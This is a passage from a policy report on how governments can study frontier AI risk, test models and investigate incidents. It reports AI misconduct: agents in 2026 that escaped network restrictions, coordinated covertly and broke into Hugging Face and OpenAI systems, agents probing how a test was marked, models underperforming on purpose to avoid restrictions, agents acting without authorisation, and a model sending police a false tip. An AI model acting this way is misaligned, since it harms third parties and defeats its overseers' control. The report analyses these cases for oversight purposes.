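| 7. Who could stop a dangerous system? | Laws, contracts, emergency plans and shutdown tests | Governments, developers and cloud companies | Parliament, with engineers' help |

### What the systems can do, and how they could cause harm

Test scores alone are not enough to answer the first question. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A study therefore also needs records of what happens when people use the models.

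To answer the second question, a study should trace each route to disaster. For loss of control, the same report identifies three conditions: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate where it has the opportunity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in September that similar conditions had occurred together in the Hugging Face break-in. Separating these conditions is useful because governments can act on the third without waiting for better science. An agent that can rent computing power has an opportunity to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, and a law could limit what agents are permitted to do.

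People may also lose control more slowly, by coming to depend on AI too much to take decisions back, even if it does nothing to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "passive" loss of control and says that researchers have studied it very little.

Assessing misuse requires different evidence. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs instructions, materials and laboratory skill, and a model may help with only some of these. Some of the evidence is also secret. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites a speech by the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. An inquiry whose members have security clearance could see the intelligence behind such a warning, which a panel that reviews published research cannot.

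### How likely severe harm is

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%.

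A study should not average these figures. The forecasters' estimate deserves some doubt, because in the same tournament they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement about an event with no precedent, so nobody can check it against a record.

People's reasons for their views on catastrophic AI risk are easier to examine than their numerical estimates of it. Bengio and colleagues report that people who find catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers can collect evidence on both claims. A scientific panel is better placed than a parliamentary inquiry to weigh that evidence, because legislators would mostly hear confident witnesses contradict one another.

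The panel would also have to express its uncertainty clearly. AISI said it remained "highly uncertain" about the warning it sent to Andy Burnham, which Byrne quotes. This is honest, but a prime minister cannot tell whether it means a one-in-five chance or a four-in-five chance. Fixed terms for levels of probability, like those the IPCC uses, would help.

### Safeguards, and what happens before release

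Engineers in mature industries can often say how frequently a critical part will fail. Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harm. A clean test result is weak evidence of safety, because red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) often miss faults, especially when they have limited time or access. An inquiry or panel should ask how hard the testers tried and what the developer let them see.

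A scientific panel can review published tests, but it cannot find out who approved a particular experiment inside a company. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. More details of the OpenAI case came out only later, and members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

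In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how confident the government was in developers' pre-release testing. To answer that, the government relies heavily on AISI, which in turn depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat. AJ Bell also mentions a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

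This is the best argument for an inquiry with legal powers. But even a committee without those powers can question people in public, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did in October when it put former employees' accounts to the developers. Such questioning is valuable because commercial incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own products, as the 2025 Safety Report warns.

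### Why acceptable risk is a political judgement

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total level of AI risk that society is willing to accept. It recommends eventually expressing this as probability multiplied by severity, as some other industries do.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year (10,000 ÷ 1,000). If the model also helps doctors save 50 lives a year, releasing it would save a net 40 lives a year on average. But people who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than ten deaths every year for a thousand years, or whether a benefit to patients justifies a risk to people who never agreed to it.

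The US nuclear regulator faced this kind of choice in 1983, when it set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. Engineers could calculate whether a plant met the goal, but no experiment could show that the right figure was 0.1% and not 1%. Scientists can still inform the choice by narrowing the estimates of risk, or by pointing out that a government tolerates much greater risks elsewhere.

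AI companies now make this judgement mostly by themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that was, and had set no criteria for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do, as a stand-in for how likely and severe the harm would be. Many also consider only "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the models already on sale, small increases can add up. Five successive releases that each raise the risk by 10% leave it 61% higher, yet each company could truthfully say its own model made little difference.

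Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). The general point is reasonable, since people accept some deaths from cars and medicines. But OpenAI earns money from broad access, and many people who might be harmed have no say in what it releases.

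The Business Committee wants the government to decide instead, and Burnham also said in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments". But elected governments want economic growth before the next election and may accept a risk that falls largely on other countries. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* therefore argues for internationally agreed risk levels, as in civil nuclear power and aviation.

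### Who could stop a dangerous system

An inquiry or panel should establish who would notice if an AI agent copied itself to rented servers in three countries, who could order the cloud companies to shut the servers down, and how long this would take at night. It should also ask what authorities could do about a model with published weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

In February 2026 an MP asked Narayan what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. In a written answer in March, he described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI within its developers' intentions, but he did not name a coordinating mechanism. Parliament is well placed to keep asking because the question concerns the duties of ministers and officials, but it would need engineers to judge whether a shutdown would work.

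### The evidence dilemma

Governments will have to take some of these decisions before they have good answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an early account of this evidence dilemma from the Safety Report. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI improves suddenly.

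Narayan also said in his March answer that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". By his own account, he had seen no overall analysis of the gaps, so if the government will act only on evidence, it has to collect that evidence first.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that collecting evidence should be the first aim of regulation. They propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks, and find room for improvement in Britain, the United States, China, the EU and three other countries. They warn that calls for more evidence protected the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. The warning is fair, but the comparison has limits because scientists had already documented many deaths from smoking by the 1960s, whereas nobody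 has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control of AI.

One answer to the dilemma is to take precautions now, for example by restricting a type of model until researchers understand it better. This makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible. The main drawback is the harm that false alarms can cause. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine slightly raised the risk of a paralysing nerve disorder. OpenAI's caution in 2019 did much less harm. The company feared misuse of GPT-2, an early language model, so it held back the full version for about nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

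A long ban on a useful model would do more harm than that delay. Patients might wait longer for new treatments, developers might move abroad, and people might ignore the next warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. It would put off addressing some risks until more evidence is available, partly because AI progress does not usually come in large jumps. As a developer, Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which would be a poor guide if a large jump did occur.

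Governments could instead set triggers in advance, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2023, so that stricter rules apply once a model crosses a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to define thresholds for intolerable risk. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, still had no thresholds in November 2026, according to the Business Committee.

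Triggers depend on good measurement. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and these can miss models that gain abilities by using more computing power when they answer. Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A badly chosen trigger could miss a dangerous model or impose heavy costs on the developer of a harmless one.

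The remaining option is to require developers to produce the evidence before they release a model. This puts the work on the people who know most about the product and gives them a reason to do it. The expense could shut out smaller companies, though, and regulators would need enough expertise to recognise a weak case. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe, a strict demand for proof would amount to a ban, and a false alarm would then do as much harm as under an explicit ban.

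Governments can combine these approaches. Requiring evidence from all frontier developers is a good first step because it also reduces the uncertainty behind the dilemma. Triggers suit dangers that testers can measure, and outright restrictions are easiest to justify for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a virus.

### Frontier risks alone, or all harms?

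The case for studying only frontier risks is that they need the most expert attention and tend to get less of it in a broad study. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report because the evidence dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. Australia's broader Senate inquiry gave advanced AI risk four paragraphs.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes the best case for covering all harms. AI already harms people, for example when facial recognition is used on them in public without their consent. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no body coordinates their work, so victims may have nowhere to seek help. An inquiry that ignored these people because a worse harm might come later would be hard to defend.

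A stronger objection is that studying extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and wanted more focus on near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. Some sceptics also argue that forecasts more than ten years ahead are too unreliable to guide policy, and that the odds of human extinction can't be estimated from history because it has never happened.

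Incident reports and outside access to models would help with both present harms and larger risks. The break-ins of 2026 were cyberattacks, which the Lords had classed as a near-term danger, but they also became the leading evidence on loss of control. Most official inquiries outside Britain barely discussed extinction scenarios. But staff and hearing time are limited, so an inquiry into frontier AI should include present harms where they share a cause or remedy with the larger risks, and leave the rest to a separate body with its own budget.

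### Civilian AI alone, or military AI too?

Leaving out military AI makes international cooperation easier. Governments are more likely to accept a panel that does not ask about their weapons, and its experts can publish everything they use. The UN Panel, for example, excludes military AI.

Armed forces may connect AI to the critical systems where a failure would do the most damage, and outsiders see little of how they test it. Secrecy extends beyond the armed forces. The White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to Hiscott and colleagues.

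An international panel probably has to exclude military AI to keep its members. But a national inquiry can hear secret evidence in private, so it has less reason to leave out military uses, which could be among the most dangerous.

### Facts alone, or recommendations too?

A panel that reports only facts can keep the support of governments that disagree about policy. If it recommends a ban, opponents can dismiss its evidence as advocacy. Its members' scientific knowledge also gives them no special authority to decide how to trade safety against growth.

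A minister can welcome a report that contains only facts and then do nothing. Recommendations give the government something specific to accept or refuse, and people who have just studied the evidence often know which measures are workable. As a compromise, a panel can explain what each option would probably achieve and cost, and leave the choice to legislators, who answer to voters.

### Model terms of reference

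These terms are an illustration written for this report, and no government has adopted them. They assume a national inquiry with the power to compel witnesses and documents.

1. **Examine frontier models and agents, including those that companies use internally before release.** The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.
2. **Establish what these systems can do, using both tests and records of real use.** Models with similar test scores can behave very differently in use.
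3. **Trace the main routes to severe harm through misuse and loss of control, and include present harms that share a cause or remedy.** This keeps the inquiry focused without ignoring people whom AI already harms.
4. **State how likely each severe harm is, in terms with fixed meanings, and explain who disagrees and why.** Estimates of extinction risk differ too widely for an average to be useful.
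5. **Check developers' claims about safeguards against independent evidence.** Developers have a financial interest in the answer.
6. **Obtain internal records of decisions made before release, and protect employees who give evidence.** Published research cannot show what managers knew.
7. **Hear evidence on military and intelligence uses in private, and publish as much as security allows.** A national inquiry can examine what an international panel has to leave out.
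8. **Set out several possible levels of acceptable risk, with the consequences of each, for parliament to decide.** Experts can describe the choice but have no special authority to make it.
9. **Identify who could stop a dangerous system, and run an exercise to see how long it would take.** A legal power is of little use if it works too slowly.
10. **Recommend measures within a year, with an interim report after three months, and state what each would cost if the danger proved real and if it proved a false alarm.** Capabilities may change several times over during a longer inquiry, and both kinds of mistake can do harm.

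## Shared testing and the investigation of incidents

Scientific panels review evidence that others have produced. Governments can add to that evidence by testing frontier models before anything goes wrong and by investigating incidents afterwards. Governments have more practice at testing, but in most countries both activities depend on what developers agree to show them.

### What AISI does and how it gets models

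Britain founded AISI in November 2023. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects of AISI's tests: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people. In a typical test, staff give a model a series of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. They also attack its safeguards to see whether it will answer requests it should refuse.

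Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled about every five months since late 2024. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

No law entitles AISI to access any of these models. The journalist Paul Sandle reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others provide them under voluntary agreements. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on cooperation. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both bodies in 2025 to test and strengthen their safeguards. The developers gave the testers deeper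 access to their systems than a basic legal right to try out a model would guarantee.

### What voluntary access leaves out

In January 2026 Narayan received a written question about whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on such tests. Parliament therefore has no routine way to find out if a developer stops cooperating.

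Testing before release also misses models that nobody intends to release. The most capable model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to make public (OpenAI, 2026). An agreement covering only upcoming products would not have given AISI the prototype to test, even if OpenAI had complied fully.

A bad test result also has no legal consequence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed in July that a dedicated regulator should be able to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that ministers had left open the possibility of putting pre-release testing on a statutory footing.

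British law might not be enough to guarantee testing, because the American government can also block it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in *The Telegraph* that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then lifted the block in October. Even a developer that wanted to cooperate with AISI could not have overridden the block.

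Testing can cause incidents too. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, an agent that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against a real software project. AISI published a report on the incident and, in October, an account of its new security measures and the work still to do. This openness was commendable, but AISI was investigating itself, much as OpenAI was.

### The International Network

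AISI's main forum for working with similar bodies abroad is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which produces more notable models than any country except the United States, is not a member.

The members founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed its name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The Network had concentrated on testing methods from the start, though dropping "safety" from its name could look like a retreat. Britain is coordinating it in 2026. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in September,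 said that AISI also shares the latest information on frontier models with its counterparts, especially where it concerns national security.

The members have run three joint exercises. In the 2024 pilot they tested one model on two software platforms, and NIST, the American standards institute, recorded their discussion of how differences in method had affected the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes that exercise.

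The third and largest exercise tested agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, every member except the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments.

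In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases, slightly better than in other languages overall. Even in the easiest combinations of model and risk, they passed 60–70% of the time, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise, which tested models only in conversation. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop does not measure exactly how much riskier agents are. But it is large enough that a good score in conversation is poor evidence that a model is safe as an agent.

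### Why results are hard to compare

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester in one country who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester in another who allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both could report accurately on the same model, but a minister who read only the headlines would think one country had found a much more dangerous system.

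Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office examined choices like this in the exercise's cyber security strand. They gave two openly available models the same tasks and varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as they increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Raising the amount of text each agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes, though a more capable model might have made better use of it. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so some of those failures may have had little to do with ability.

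The judging models are another source of error. In Singapore's strand, one disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. Two institutes that used different judging models could easily reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

The Network is responding by standardising methods and making testers report them. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start testing, publish their methods and state their uncertainty. The members' first best-practice document followed in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It covers the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable.

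Full publication has risks, however. A test on biological weapons may contain material that could help someone build one, and a developer could train a model on a published test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal to disclose the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details. This is sensible, though it means outsiders cannot fully repeat the most important tests.

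The institutes have learned how to test models through the exercises so far, but the exercises have not produced a joint assessment of an unreleased frontier model, which is what a government without its own access would most want from the Network.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cyber security training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated with one another when they should have been separate. They then broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a popular website where people share AI models and data. Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

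Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI says its own security team also spotted the activity. But according to The Decoder, a technology news site, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds on average.

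Several organisations have examined the incident, with very different access:

| Who examined it | What they could see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | Did not at first know whose agents they were |
| OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike | OpenAI's records and models | OpenAI was investigating itself |
| METR and Redwood Research, two research groups | About 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report |
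| UN Panel | The companies' disclosures, METR's report and published research | No access of its own |
| EU AI Office | What OpenAI reported, plus anything it demands | Had not finished by the end of November |

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice to fill gaps they had identified. They spent six days on its premises in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs.

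Even so, METR's report changed the explanation. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to steal the answers to a test, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be marked. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. A developer that accepted only the original explanation might guard its answers better but keep setting impossible tasks.

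METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Its investigators said this pressure influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

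*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had revealed six incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in and was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

### The Science Committee's questions

On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan for the Commons science committee. Her letter, on the House of Commons website, asks four things about the incident:

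- What did the government think it meant for Britain's approach to AI safety?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and did he consider them adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident was it in their tests before release?
- Were voluntary commitments still enough, or was the government considering new legal requirements?

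Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, would remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. She asked how ministers had assessed the conflict of interest and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She wanted replies by 18 September.

The question about reporting was probably the most useful because it has a factual answer. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law. She did not ask in the letter what OpenAI knew before the tests, and a minister could hardly have told her.

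### What the UN Panel could conclude

The UN Panel's thematic brief of 21 September examines the incident. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions together could cause loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. The OpenAI agents met all three.

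The Panel draws two lessons. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic cyber security and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. The second, more serious lesson is that training itself can produce agents that form their own goals, disobey safety instructions they have understood and hide what they are doing. Better cyber security would help with the first problem but might not contain a future agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

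The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The Panel also warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. Both cautions are reasonable. One incident is not enough to estimate a probability, and the agents were narrowly focused on passing a test, which is some way from a lasting attempt to escape human control.

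The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on METR's investigation, disclosures by the two companies and wider research. This reliance matters most for the Panel's claim about training, because the terms of METR's investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training. The Panel had experiments on other models and OpenAI's account of those incidents, but no independent examination of them.

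A panel limited to existing research can review an investigation but cannot carry one out. It cannot request a missing log or see what its sources have redacted. It can still compare incidents and explain what they have in common, which an investigator working on a single case may miss. The UN Panel did this well, but such comparisons depend on somebody else collecting the facts first.

### Who has to report an incident

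Existing laws would not reliably reveal such facts. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define a critical incident narrowly, and no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

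The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the definition of a serious incident centres on death, injury, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Guidance from the European Commission adds cyber security breaches, but it is not binding.

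Companies have chosen when and how to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government about the breach of the government's health statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

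A short reporting deadline would not have prevented every delay. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a crime. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. A reporting law therefore also needs to require monitoring.

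In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that would help if developers followed it. It covers any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that defeats its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot tamper with, and find the root cause before restarting a system.

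### How aviation and nuclear power do it

The aviation rules are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, with advisers from the companies involved. Investigators have unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. They should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which police and courts can do separately.

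Had these rules applied to the Australian portal breach, Australia would have led the investigation, with American officials taking part and OpenAI engineers advising them. This arrangement would suit the many countries that use frontier models but do not build them.

The 737 MAX crashes show both the value and the limits of the system, in which investigators can explain a danger but someone else must have the power to ground the aircraft. When one of these Boeing aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Indonesia led the investigation with American help and found that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Regulators warned pilots within days but let the aircraft keep flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people, seven months before Indonesia published its final report.

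Countries can also abuse their right to lead an investigation. After Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, Iran led the investigation and took six months to have the flight recorders read. If a government's own AI agent caused an incident, that government's investigators would face the same conflict of interest.

Nuclear reporting is partly binding and partly voluntary. In 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring a country to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident to any other country it could significantly affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Like Sweden in 1986, Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's agents from its own systems and not from OpenAI.

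For less serious events, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. National coordinators submit reports on what went wrong, why, and what others should learn, and participants keep the full reports confidential. The accident at Three Mile Island shows why this is useful. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island, who had not heard about the lesson from Davis-Besse, made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

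### What an AI equivalent would need

| Requirement | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, for accidents and serious incidents | Yes, if another country may be affected; otherwise voluntary | Narrow state and EU laws |
| Preserved logs | Flight recorders, which investigators secure | National rules | Voluntary US guidance |
| Access rights | Unrestricted for investigators | For national regulators, not for the IAEA's reporting system | By invitation, except in the EU |
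| Protected testimony | Yes, unless the authorities decide that disclosure matters more | Confidential reports | No general protection |
| Separation from blame | Yes | Yes, in the reporting system | No dedicated body |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from an AI governance research group, proposes rules that would fill much of the last column. The duty to report would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, fix what went wrong and share the lessons with the industry. GovAI also wants a more reliable way to trace an agent to its developer. With one, Hugging Face would not have had to ask the police to find an unknown attacker.

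Investigators of AI incidents would need to preserve the model as well as its logs. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it, so an investigator could in principle run it again under controlled conditions. Investigators would also need substantial computing power. The records METR received were so long that its investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

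An AI investigation body should probably be separate from existing testing and enforcement bodies. AISI has the expertise but depends on developers' goodwill and has had an incident of its own. The US Federal Trade Commission has legal powers, but its job is to establish whether a company broke the law, which gives witnesses a reason to say as little as possible.

### Security, trade secrets and candour

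Someone could use a detailed report to repeat an attack, particularly before the affected companies have repaired their systems. Letting more people examine an unreleased model also creates more chances for someone to steal it. These are good reasons to control who sees the evidence and where they see it. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and full reports in the nuclear system circulate only among participants. An AI body could likewise publish the causes and recommendations while giving the technical details only to those who need them.

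Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing access. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. METR still judged that these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. The main problem was that OpenAI decided what to withhold. In a statutory system, the investigators could make that decision, and a company that disagreed could appeal to a court.

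Liability is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be just as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests trialling a "safe harbour", which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. American aviation has had something similar since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and if they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

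A safe harbour that is too generous could let a negligent company escape responsibility by confessing quickly, and the people it harmed might never get compensation. A narrower version would protect what employees tell investigators but leave the logs, contracts and test approvals available to courts. Victims could still use those records to prove their case, and engineers could explain bad decisions to investigators without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

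## From studying the risk to international agreement

The UN process doesn't require governments to make commitments or change policy in response to scientific findings about AI, even findings they accept. The UN Panel publishes its annual report, governments discuss it at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in 2027 they will review the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create both. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, have to review their controls after each assessment. No treaty on frontier AI imposes such a duty, so governments have made most of their promises at summits, in texts that no court can enforce.

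### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Main promises | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and keep meeting | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | The International AI Safety Report and three more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments: define thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. Companies: publish safety frameworks with thresholds of their own | 27 countries and the EU, but not China; 16 companies | Most of the companies published frameworks; governments agreed no common thresholds |
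| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused | Aims too general to check |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No agreed way to check progress |

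Apart from Seoul, each summit attracted more signatories than the one before, but the promises became easier to keep. At Bletchley Park, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. By New Delhi, they were mostly discussing how to share the benefits. Only the Seoul promise on thresholds would have required governments to decide how much risk was too much, and they missed their own deadline for it. Britain refused to sign in Paris on the respectable grounds that the text did too little about national security and to clarify global governance in practice.

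### Geneva and the Security Council

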